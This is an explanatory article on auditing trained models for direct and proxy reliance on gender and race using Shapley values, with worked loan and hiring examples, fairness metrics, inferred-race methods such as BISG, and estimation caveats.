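# Using Shapley values to audit trained models for reliance on gender, race and other sensitive attributes

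## Background: Shapley values, sensitive attributes and model audits

A Shapley value is one participant's share of a total that several participants produced together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Statisticians and computer scientists later applied it to predictive models, treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the proceeds. Suppose a lender's model gives one applicant a score of 22 and a comparison applicant a score of 10. Shapley values divide the 12-point difference among the inputs on which the two applicants differ, and each input's share is called its attribution. Auditors compute attributions to find out whether a model's decisions depend on gender, race or another sensitive attribute.

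Such an audit begins after training is over. Training fits a model to past records, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and produces a fixed rule that turns inputs into an output. The auditor does not change the rule, but feeds it real and altered records and studies the results. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) assumes black-box access, meaning that the auditor controls every input, sees every output and has the dataset on which the system operates, but need not look inside the system.

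The auditor wants to know which inputs affect the outputs of the particular model that rejected the applicants. A statistician might use the same data to ask the broader question of whether gender helps to predict repayment at all, which they could answer by training new models with and without gender and comparing them.

### Sensitive attributes and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that decisions should not, or legally may not, depend on, such as gender in a job application. A proxy is an input that is statistically associated with a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it. For example, postcode is a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so a lender who deletes the race column but keeps the postcode may still produce scores that correlate with race.

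A model can therefore depend on gender through direct use or proxy use. Direct use means that the model's output changes when gender alone changes. Proxy use means that the model relies on other inputs for the information they carry about gender.

Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company that screens applicants by software. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and men can on average lift more. The software approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value and the number of women approved does not change. When she does the same with lifting ability, women's approvals go up by 20%. So the software makes no direct use of gender, and an attribution method built on this kind of replacement will give gender zero. Women still fare worse than men, because lifting ability and gender go together. This is the central difficulty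 in auditing with Shapley values: the inputs are correlated, and a zero for gender can sit next to a large difference between men and women. (Whether the company may screen for lifting ability is a separate matter. The association with gender makes it a possible proxy, but lifting is also the job.)

### The Shapley value

In game theory, Shapley values are defined for a set N of n players. Any subset S of N is a coalition, and a value function v assigns to each coalition the amount v(S) that its members can obtain by themselves.

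Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the division of the players' joint earnings as a random queue. The players line up, with every order equally likely, and each receives whatever she adds to the coalition of those already in line. Her Shapley value is the average of that amount over all orders. One of his examples is a market in gloves, where a matching pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. One trader has a left glove and two have a right glove each. The left-glove trader completes a pair in four of the six possible orders, since she does so unless she comes first, and her value is therefore 2/3. Each right-glove trader completes a pair only when she comes second, directly after the left-glove trader. This happens in one order out of six, so her value is 1/6. The right-glove traders receive little because either can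 replace the other, even though no pair could be sold without a right glove.

In symbols, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The difference in brackets is what i adds to S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the members of S stand ahead of i in the queue: they can line up in |S|! ways, the players behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders altogether.

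For a model, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the output the auditor assigns when only the inputs in S are known. A trained model usually cannot run with missing inputs, so the auditor has to fill them in, and different ways of doing this give different value functions. The simplest method replaces the missing inputs with fixed reference values, known as a baseline.

Suppose a lending model computes the score 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, where a is 1 if the applicant owns a home and b is 1 if she has held the same job for five years; otherwise they are 0. The baseline is a = b = 0, and the applicant has a = b = 1. The four coalition values are 10 with neither feature set to the applicant's value, 14 with only a, 12 with only b, and 22 with both.

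| Order | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 14 − 10 = 4 | 22 − 14 = 8 |
| b first, then a | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

Home ownership receives 7 and steady employment 5, which add up to the 12 points between the baseline and the applicant. The same values result from giving each input the points it earns alone, 4 for home ownership and 2 for steady employment, and splitting equally the 6 points that appear only when both are present. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, derive their attributions this way. They use equal shares because the interaction would not exist if any of the inputs involved were missing. This is a sensible convention, but nothing in the lending formula assigns 3 of the 6 points to home ownership.

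Changing one input at a time can fail to detect inputs that affect the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one part is true. Hiding either 1 alone leaves the result certain, so both inputs look irrelevant. With both hidden, the chance of a true result is 3/4, so knowing the inputs raises it by 1/4, and the Shapley value gives each input 1/8. Real models behave like this too. In a census dataset on income, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input had any influence on the classification when varied alone.

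The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the lending example is a person who owns a home (a = 1, b = 0), the score goes from 14 to 22 and steady employment receives all 8 points, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the product of two inputs, and treat both attributions as valid answers to different questions.

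Exact calculation requires v for every coalition, which means four values with two inputs and over a million with twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty inputs. With more inputs, software usually averages over a random sample of orders or takes shortcuts that a particular type of model allows.

### Properties that an audit relies on

The attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), the model's output for the person minus the baseline output. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition also receive equal attributions, as the right-glove traders did.

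An input that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero. This condition applies to the value function v rather than the model, so whether an input that the model ignores receives zero depends on how the auditor fills the blanks. If she uses fixed values or values from other people's records, the ignored input cannot affect v, and its attribution is zero. If she uses values that are likely given the known inputs, knowing an applicant's gender changes the guess about lifting ability, and gender can receive a share from a model that never uses it. Sarpong and Commey note that filling blanks from records at large and filling them with values likely given the known inputs agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

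Shapley values are also linear. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Shapley proved that only one rule combines linearity with efficiency, equal treatment and zero for players who add nothing. Sarpong and Commey sketch why. Any value function is a weighted sum of elementary games, each of which has value 1 if all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group add nothing, so they get zero, and the members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. Linearity then determines the attributions for the whole sum. The lending formula is already such a sum, with weights of 4 for a, 2 for b and 6 for the pair.

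Datta and colleagues write that linearity "makes little intuitive sense" for measuring influence, and prefer a result that Peyton Young published in 1985. Young replaced linearity with a monotonicity condition, which requires that if an input adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its value in the first game is not lower. Only Shapley's formula satisfies this condition together with efficiency and equal treatment. The case for Shapley's weights is therefore fairly solid once the auditor has chosen a value function, but it doesn't help the auditor choose one.

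### One person and many people

The attributions described so far are local, meaning each explains a single prediction. An audit usually also needs a global figure, and the two common ways of averaging local attributions can give very different impressions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that if the auditor treats the inputs as independent, an input's attribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. For example, suppose a linear model deducts 6 points from every woman's score, and half the applicants are women. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, the average is 0.5, so gender receives an attribution of −3 for each woman and +3 for each man.

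The mean absolute value is 3. It measures how much gender moves scores but not in which direction, so it would also be 3 if the model deducted 6 points from men instead of women. The signed mean is −3 for women and +3 for men, and the difference between them is the 6-point deduction. Over all applicants, these values cancel and the signed mean is 0, so an auditor who looked only at that number would conclude that gender had no effect.

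Signed means have the advantage of still adding up across inputs to the average output minus the average baseline, because Shapley values are linear. Mean absolute values generally do not add up this way. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) average signed local values into global ones to keep the Shapley properties.

### Differences between groups

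Attributions describe inputs. To describe how a model treats two groups, auditors need separate measures. Write f(X) for the model's output on inputs X, A for the sensitive attribute (0 for one group, 1 for the other) and Y for the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. Demographic parity requires the output to be statistically independent of A. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs:

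E(f(X) | A = 0) − E(f(X) | A = 1)

where E stands for the average and the bar for "among people with". For a yes-or-no decision this is the difference between the two approval rates. Some tests use the ratio of the rates instead. Datta and colleagues choose the difference because the ratio becomes unstable when approvals are rare.

Equalised odds requires the output to be independent of A among people with the same true outcome. For a decision D, where D = 1 means approval, it says

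P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

so that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do bad ones.

A model can satisfy equalised odds without satisfying demographic parity. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay, and the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their gender. The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it approves 76 men and 62 women, a demographic parity gap of 14 percentage points. Begley and colleagues also discuss a standard between the two, conditional demographic parity, which compares people who are alike in some respect that is a legitimate ground for distinction. The moving company's software would meet this standard if lifting ability were such a ground.

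### A short history

Statisticians reached Shapley's formula partly by accident. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the idea in regression to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who in 1980 proposed adding predictors one at a time and averaging each one's gain in explained variance over all orders. Chevan and Sutherland extended the method to other regressions in 1991 without recognising the Shapley value in it. According to Pintér, in *Regression games*, Stufken pointed out the connection a year later. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, then reached the same method from game theory while looking for a way to compare predictors whose correlations distort ordinary regression coefficients. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain single classifications rather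 than whole datasets. Their first method retrained the classifier for every subset of inputs, but their 2010 version did not need to, so it could be used on a finished model. In 2016 Datta and colleagues applied Shapley values to questions about discrimination, with experiments on income classification and predictive policing. A year later Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which brought six existing explanation methods under one formula and added faster ways to estimate it. They defined SHAP values by filling in missing inputs according to how likely their values are given the known ones. To make the calculation manageable, they also allowed inputs to be treated as independent, although a sensitive attribute is never independent of its proxies.

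## Deciding what the audit should find out

"Does this model discriminate?" is too vague to measure. An auditor needs to split it into at least four questions:

- Direct use: does the model use the sensitive attribute itself?
- Proxy use: does it use other inputs as stand-ins for the attribute?
- Outcomes: do the groups get different outputs on average?
- Process: does the model reach the groups' outputs in different ways, whether or not the averages differ?

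The answers often differ, and each question needs its own measurement. A zero attribution for race is evidence only about whether the model uses race directly, but a reader of the audit could easily take it as an answer to all four questions.

### A lender with and without data on race

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use the example of a lender that sets interest rates. Here it is with definite numbers. The lender holds three facts about each applicant:

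- Race, z, is +1 for white applicants and −1 for non-white applicants, in equal numbers.
- Salary, x₁, is measured relative to the average. It has variance 1 and is independent of race and neighbourhood.
- The postcode score, x₂, is higher in wealthier neighbourhoods. It equals 0.6z + 0.8e, where e is independent random noise with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

Since z and e both have variance 1, the variance of x₂ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its correlation with race is 0.6.

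In the past, clerks charged base − x₁ − z. A white applicant therefore paid 2 percentage points less than a non-white applicant with the same salary, and postcode did not affect the rate. The lender now fits a linear model to these rates by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error.

Model A receives all three inputs, so it can reproduce past rates exactly and learns base − x₁ − z. Its average rate is base − 1 for white applicants and base + 1 for non-white applicants, a gap of 2 points.

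Model B receives only salary and postcode. These two are uncorrelated, so least squares gives each the weight it would get alone, which is its covariance with the past rate divided by its own variance. For salary this is −1. For postcode it is

Cov(x₂, base − x₁ − z) / Var(x₂) = −Cov(0.6z + 0.8e, z) / 1 = −0.6

Model B's rate is therefore base − x₁ − 0.6x₂. The average postcode score is 0.6 for white applicants and −0.6 for non-white applicants, so their average rates are base − 0.36 and base + 0.36, a gap of 0.72 points. More generally, if the correlation between postcode and race is r, the weight on postcode is −r and the gap is 2r². With r = 0.9, the gap would be 1.62 points, most of the original 2-point gap.

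Interventional Shapley values fill in missing inputs from other people's records and ignore correlations with the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives these group averages:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | base − x₁ − z | base − x₁ − 0.6x₂ |
| Gap between groups | 2 | 0.72 |
| Attribution of race (white / non-white) | −1 / +1 | 0 / 0 |
| Attribution of postcode (white / non-white) | 0 / 0 | −0.36 / +0.36 |
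| Attribution of salary (white / non-white) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In Model B race gets zero and the postcode carries the whole gap. (Conditional Shapley values, which fill in values that are likely given the known inputs, would give race a share even here.)

Dropping race also changes who is penalised. For a white applicant with a postcode score of −1, Model A's output is base − x₁ − 1 and Model B's is base − x₁ + 0.6, which is 1.6 points higher and so worse for her. Part of the old penalty on race has become a penalty on neighbourhood, which also affects white people in poor neighbourhoods.

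### How to measure each one

Direct use is the easiest to test. The auditor changes z from +1 to −1, holds everything else fixed and looks at the output. The rate rises by 2 points in Model A and does not change in Model B. The interventional attribution of race agrees with this test in both models.

To check for proxy use, the auditor needs two facts about an input. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) separates proxy capacity, the link between the input and the sensitive attribute, from proxy use, the extent to which the input drives the predictions. The postcode has the same proxy capacity in both models, since its correlation with race is 0.6 in each, but only Model B uses it. The auditor can't tell the two models apart from correlations alone, so she also needs the postcode's attribution.

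An input can reveal race and strongly influence a model without acting as a proxy for race. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) compare several imaginary banks. One lends only in mostly white postcodes, which is proxy use. Another lends in two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly black. Postcode reveals race and fully determines this bank's decisions, but living in one of the two postcodes is unrelated to race. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore look for proxies among the steps of the calculation as well as the inputs, which requires access to the model's code. An auditor who has only Shapley values can partly check for proxy use by comparing the postcode's attributions across races, which differ at the first bank but not at the second.

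To compare outcomes between groups, the auditor measures the demographic parity gap and has to decide whether to compute it on scores or on decisions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model's only input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a person's group depends on the square of that number. If the score is the input itself, both groups have an average score of 0, so there is no gap in scores. But a lender who approves scores above 1.5 would approve half of the people at ±2 and nobody at ±1.

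To study process, Mougan and colleagues compare the groups' attributions. They say that a model gives equal treatment if the attributions are statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. This is stricter than demographic parity. Attributions add up to the output minus a constant, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, the outputs do too. The reverse is false, as they show with a model that adds two inputs. In one group the first input lies between −3 and −1 and the second is normally distributed around 2, and in the other group the inputs are swapped. The sums have identical distributions. If the whole population serves as the background sample, however, the first input's attribution averages −2 in one group and +2 in the other. Their test for such differences is to train a second model to guess people's group from their attributions. If it does no better than chance,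 the auditor has found no sign of unequal treatment. (The second model does not see the attribution of the sensitive attribute itself, so Model A would pass. The auditor still has to test for direct use separately.)

Comparing attributions can also miss a difference in process. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues describe a bank that favours white applicants but hides it by also offering loans to people who have little interest in one. Suppose half of each group is keen on a loan, and the bank approves keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant applicants from black postcodes. Approval rates are equal, but most of the black applicants who are offered a loan will turn it down. If the two kinds of postcode are equally common, knowing only the postcode, or only the level of interest, leaves the chance of approval at 1/2. Postcode and interest then each receive +1/4 for every approved applicant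 and −1/4 for every rejected one. The attributions have the same distribution for both races, although the bank approves every keen white applicant and no keen black applicants. An auditor would find this by comparing approval rates among keen applicants only.

Assuming for simplicity that the banks' postcodes track race exactly, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Direct use | Proxy use | Average gap | Attributions differ by group |
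|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | 2 points | yes, but only those of race |
| Model B | no | yes | 0.72 points | yes |
| Bank lending in one white and one black postcode | no | no | none | no |
| Bank that hides its preference | no | yes | none | no |
| Sum of two swapped inputs | no | arguable: each input reveals the group, but the sum does not | none | yes |

### Leaving the attribute out

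Many organisations try to avoid discrimination by never giving the model the sensitive attribute, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of removing gender and ethnicity from CVs before a hiring decision, and says this is generally insufficient because of proxies. Model B meets the standard but still charges non-white applicants more.

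Results on real data are similar. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing gender from the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers use to predict income, barely changed either the accuracy of several algorithms or the disparity between men and women. In 2016, Datta and colleagues trained four types of classifier on Adult and four on a survey of young Americans with arrest records, each with and without gender. Leaving gender out necessarily reduced its measured influence to zero, but the disparity between the sexes fell in four of the eight cases and rose in the other four.

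The effect of leaving out the sensitive attribute depends on how well the other inputs can replace it. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well they can by training classifiers to predict the attribute from all the other inputs. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants and reoffending.

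They then added discrimination to the training data. In Adult they relabelled some high-earning women as low earners, trained models that never saw gender, and tested them on unaltered records. They measured the difference between men and women in the share of actual high earners whom the model recognised. This difference was 8 percentage points with the original labels, 21 when they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women, and 55 when they relabelled all of them. In COMPAS, where the proxies are weaker, the corresponding difference between races was 17 points with the original labels and 15 after they changed every favourable label for African-American defendants. The loan example is similar. Model B reproduces a share r² of the old gap, so a model without access to race can still pass on most of the past discrimination if its proxies are good, but little of it if they are poor.

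### Discrimination that removal creates

Grabowicz and colleagues point out that removing an attribute can turn another input into a proxy, as well as leave old proxies in place. The clerks didn't use postcode, and neither does Model A. Postcode affects decisions only when the lender trains a model on the clerks' decisions without race as an input.

They define three kinds of discrimination. It is direct if changing only the sensitive attribute changes the decision and the law forbids that influence. It is indirect if the decision depends on an input whose relationship with the sensitive attribute the law does not accept. It is induced if a new model changes the influence that an input associated with the attribute had in the original process. In the loan example, moving from a postcode score of −1 to +1 changes nothing in Model A but lowers the rate by 1.2 points in Model B, a change in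 influence that they call induced discrimination.

Inputs that deserve some weight can also absorb part of the missing attribute's effect. In an example from *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), salary is 1000 + 100 × education, minus 500 for immigrants, and education is correlated with ethnicity. A regression that leaves out ethnicity gives education the wrong weight, because that weight combines education's true effect of 100 with part of the immigrant penalty. An auditor who saw only this model's attributions could not separate the two. The paper's remedy is to include ethnicity when fitting the model and then delete its term.

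Grabowicz and colleagues propose a general version of this. They train the model with the sensitive attribute and average its prediction over the attribute's distribution in the population. For the loans, this gives base − x₁ because the average of z is zero, and the gap disappears.

They used SHAP to see how often the problem arises, and measured each input's mean absolute attribution in logistic regression models. In simulated data, the outcome depended with equal weights on two inputs and the sensitive attribute, and they gradually raised the correlation between one input and the attribute. In the model trained without the attribute, that input's attribution rose with the correlation, just as the postcode's weight depends on r in Model B.

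On real data they mainly tested methods that other researchers had designed to make models fairer. They looked at the two inputs most correlated with the sensitive attribute in each dataset. These were age and number of prior offences for race in COMPAS, age and number of dependants for sex in a German credit dataset, and being a husband and having a spouse in the armed forces for sex in Adult. Most of the fairness methods produced a smaller gap between groups than the averaging method did. But they either used the sensitive attribute directly or changed the attribution of at least one of the correlated inputs, and accuracy suffered. (The COMPAS result is partly artificial, since they had deleted 500 favourable outcomes for African-Americans to make the racial bias clearer.)

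It is less clear that these changes should be called discrimination. The comparison uses the model trained with the sensitive attribute as its standard, and that model may itself rely on a proxy. Suppose the clerks had practised redlining (refusing or overcharging people because of where they live) and had set rates at base − x₁ − x₂. A model trained with race would give postcode a weight of −1 and race a weight of 0. Removing race would change nothing, so the induced discrimination would be zero, even though the gap between the groups would be 1.2 points, larger than Model B's. Grabowicz and colleagues would count this as indirect discrimination if the law rejects the use of postcode, and they advise removing such an input or correcting it for race first. The lender cannot use SHAP to determine whether that step is necessary.

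### Correlated inputs with a legitimate purpose

The moving company that screens applicants for lifting ability gets the same answers as Model B, but it has a defence the lender lacks, because the job requires lifting. Datta and colleagues note that US law may excuse such a criterion as a business necessity. In their view, whether using a particular proxy is discriminatory is often a normative judgement that depends on the task, and they intend their measurements to inform that judgement.

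Many inputs are correlated with sensitive attributes but are still treated as acceptable. University admissions offices have widely accepted standardised test scores, though these may be proxies for several sensitive attributes, and some universities have dropped them for that reason. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted less often overall but had applied to departments with lower admission rates. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, adds credit scores, which lenders treat as acceptable although they differ between demographic groups. Removing every correlated input would sometimes widen the gap between groups. In the arrest data, Datta and colleagues found that drug history was correlated with race but that using it made the racial gap smaller.

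One way to distinguish lifting ability from postcode is to ask why each helps predict the outcome. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* attributes to Prince and Schwarcz the legal view that proxy discrimination requires an input to predict the outcome because of its association with the sensitive attribute. An input that is merely correlated with race may still produce indirect discrimination of a more general kind. The postcode in the loan example meets Prince and Schwarcz's condition, because its weight in predicting past rates is −0.6 when race is left out and zero when race is included. Lifting ability would presumably still predict who can do the job after the company had taken gender into account.

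Sharma objects that under a definition like this, whether an input counts as a proxy depends on one prediction task, and prefers to measure only how strongly the input reveals group membership. That approach is simpler for a company with thousands of inputs to check. But whether an input is legitimate also depends on the task. For example, a lifting test that suits a moving company would be hard to defend at an accountancy firm.

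Regulators' tests use the same comparison of weights. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, regress insurance prices on rating factors with and without the protected attribute, and treat a large enough shift in a factor's coefficient as a sign of proxy discrimination. They test separately for conditional demographic parity, which allows prices to differ between groups only where risk factors differ. All 34 Illinois car insurers in their data failed the parity test, but the proxy discrimination test flagged only 16. Residents of minority postcodes paid $34 to $158 a year more than residents of white postcodes with comparable risk. Because the data describe postcodes, not individual drivers, Huang and Hooker present these figures as an illustration, not a verdict on any company.

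The coefficient test can mislead an auditor who can see all of a model's inputs. Model B's rates are exactly base − x₁ − 0.6x₂, so adding race to a regression on those rates leaves the postcode's coefficient at −0.6, and the test misses the proxy. In Model A, which ignores postcode, the coefficient moves from −0.6 to 0, and the test indicates a proxy. To expose the proxy in Model B, the auditor has to run the two regressions on the clerks' past rates, so she needs the training data as well as the model.

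## Obtaining the model, the data and the sensitive attribute

To compute attributions and compare them between groups, an auditor needs four things:

- The exact version of the model that makes the decisions. Organisations retrain their models, and two equally accurate versions can rely on different inputs.
- The ability to run the model on altered records. Past decisions are not enough, because they include few pairs of people who differ only in gender.
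- Records that represent the people the model decides about. A lender's training data may not, since the lender knows about repayment only for people who received loans.
- Each person's sensitive attribute, even if it is not an input. Model B in the loan example works without race, but the auditor must know applicants' race to compare the postcode's attributions between groups.

The sensitive attribute is often the hardest to get. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that US law requires lenders to collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally bars them from collecting it for other loans. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* adds that EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, and that some people prefer not to give such information.

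### When nobody recorded the attribute

The simplest way to obtain the sensitive attribute is to ask people for it. The networking site LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey, but only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for this statistically. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to calibrate.

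Another option is to link the records to an official source. North Carolina's voter file, for example, contains names and self-reported race, but covers only registered voters. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could do the linking, so that the audited company never learns anyone's race.

If neither is possible, auditors infer race from surname and address. The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which has three steps:

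1. Look up the surname in census tables to find what share of the people with that name belong to each racial group, P(r | s).
2. For each group, find what share of its members nationwide live in the person's area, P(g | r).
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group, and divide by the sum of these products over all groups.

In symbols,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose, with only two groups, that 40% of people with a woman's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 3 in 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in 100,000 white Americans live in her area. The products are in the ratio 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.6, so the probability that she is Black is 2/3.

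BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. This is not quite true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. US regulators relied on BISG in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether it was accurate enough to support the cases.

### How errors in inferred race distort a gap

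An auditor can use BISG's probabilities in two ways. She can label each person with a single group, as Meta does in its system for delivering adverts, where the threshold is a probability of 50%. Or she can avoid labels and let each person count towards every group in proportion to the probabilities, as LinkedIn does. Group j's average is then

Σ pᵢⱼ vᵢ / Σ pᵢⱼ

where vᵢ is the model's output for person i and pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i belongs to group j.

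Either method can give the wrong gap, even if the probabilities are correct. Suppose half of a lender's applicants live in a neighbourhood where everyone has a 2/3 probability of being non-white, and half in one where the probability is 1/3. The table shows the gap in interest rates that each method would find:

| Pattern of interest rates | True gap | With labels | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
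| Non-white applicants pay 2 points more in both neighbourhoods | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Everyone in the first neighbourhood pays 2 points more | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |

In the first row, each inferred group includes many people who belong to the other, which brings the averages closer together. In the second, everyone in the first neighbourhood is labelled non-white, which triples the estimated gap. Weighting is accurate there because, among people with the same surname and address, the rate is unrelated to race.

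Xin and colleagues found both effects in data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their postcode, age and gender, and compared self-reported race with BIFSG labels. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (32%) were labelled white. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing between the groups would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42. Both the mislabelling and the premiums followed the racial make-up of postcodes. For Hispanic voters, inferred race made the gap slightly smaller, at $3.32 instead of $3.55. After controlling for age, gender and neighbourhood conditions, inferred race still overstated the gap for Black voters, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

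*STRATA* (2025) cites studies in which BISG mislabelled 15% of Florida voters, often classified minorities in affluent areas as white, and biased measured gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) inferred race from surnames in the COMPAS data and measured a racial gap of 0.02 when the true gap was over 0.10. They prove that, if the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's output within each race, the error in the measured gap is at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two groups' error rates. The measured gap can therefore be furthest off when the true gap is large. They also propose correcting it by estimating the error rates from the patterns of agreement among three separate ways of inferring race.

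The weighted formula also works with attributions in place of outputs, but the distortion may differ between inputs. A postcode's attribution in a model like Model B depends only on the address, so weighting preserves its gap between groups. The gap in income's attribution will usually shrink if income differs by race within neighbourhoods. An audit with inferred race can therefore exaggerate the postcode's share of the total gap. Self-reported race for at least some people helps, because the auditor can then compute the gap both ways and compare the results.

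### Exact values, sampling and the background sample

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees without going through every coalition. Sarpong and Commey report that its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 400,000 steps per person, whereas 30 inputs have over a billion coalitions. TreeSHAP requires access to the trees themselves, so an auditor who can only query the model cannot use it. Its two versions fill in missing inputs differently, so even "exact" values depend on the version used.

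For other models, the auditor usually estimates attributions by sampling. She puts the inputs in a random order, starts from a background record, switches the inputs one by one to the applicant's values and notes how much the output changes each time. An input's estimated attribution is the average change in output when it is switched, taken over many orders. With 20 inputs, each order takes 21 queries, so 200 orders for each of 1,000 applicants would take 4.2 million queries. Halving the typical sampling error takes four times as many orders. The auditor should agree on the number of queries with the company in advance.

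KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, runs the model on a random selection of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It also needs only query access to the model, but *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) shows that repeated runs on the same record can identify different inputs as important. An auditor can easily check for this by repeating the calculation with a new random seed.

Attributions also vary with the background sample. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples gave more stable attributions and rankings, though it tested only one dataset and one neural network. It recommends a trial with about 100 records to estimate the computing time, and then the largest representative sample that the auditor has time to run.

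### Probability or log-odds

Many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome first compute the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then convert them into the probability p. Which input looks most important can depend on whether Shapley values are computed for the log-odds or the probability.

Suppose a model gives men without a past default a 75% chance of approval and women without one a 25% chance. A past default divides the odds by 10,000, so approval is practically impossible. Half of the applicants are women, and 20% of each gender have defaulted. For a man who has not defaulted, with missing inputs filled in from the other applicants, the attributions are:

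| Input | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | +1.10 | +0.225 |
| No past default | +1.84 | +0.125 |

Default history ranks first on the log-odds scale but gender ranks first on the probability scale, because log-odds can fall without limit, while a probability near zero can barely fall further. The ranking also reverses in the averages over all applicants. The mean absolute attributions of gender and default history are 1.10 and 2.95 in log-odds, but 0.20 and 0.16 in probability.

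Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often this happens in simulated data with two inputs, one of which had twice as much influence on the log-odds as the other. When log-odds averaged zero and varied moderately, the most important input differed between the log-odds and probability scales in 3.5% of cases. It differed between log-odds and the final accept-or-reject decision in 7%, and an input's attribution had opposite signs in 22%. Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output that the organisation uses, such as the decision if a lender approves or rejects applicants, or the probability of default if it sets interest rates from that probability.

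### Confidence intervals

An average attribution from a sample of applicants is only an estimate of the average for all of them. With a fixed model, the calculation is simple. As *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out, the attributions of independently chosen people are then independent draws from one distribution. If n people have attributions with mean m and standard deviation s, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

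m ± 1.96 × s / √n

For the difference between two groups, the auditor replaces s / √n with √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

In Model B, the postcode's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.48 within each race. If the auditor samples 400 white and 400 non-white applicants and finds a difference of 0.72 points, the 95% confidence interval is 0.72 ± 0.07. With 40 of each, it is 0.72 ± 0.21.

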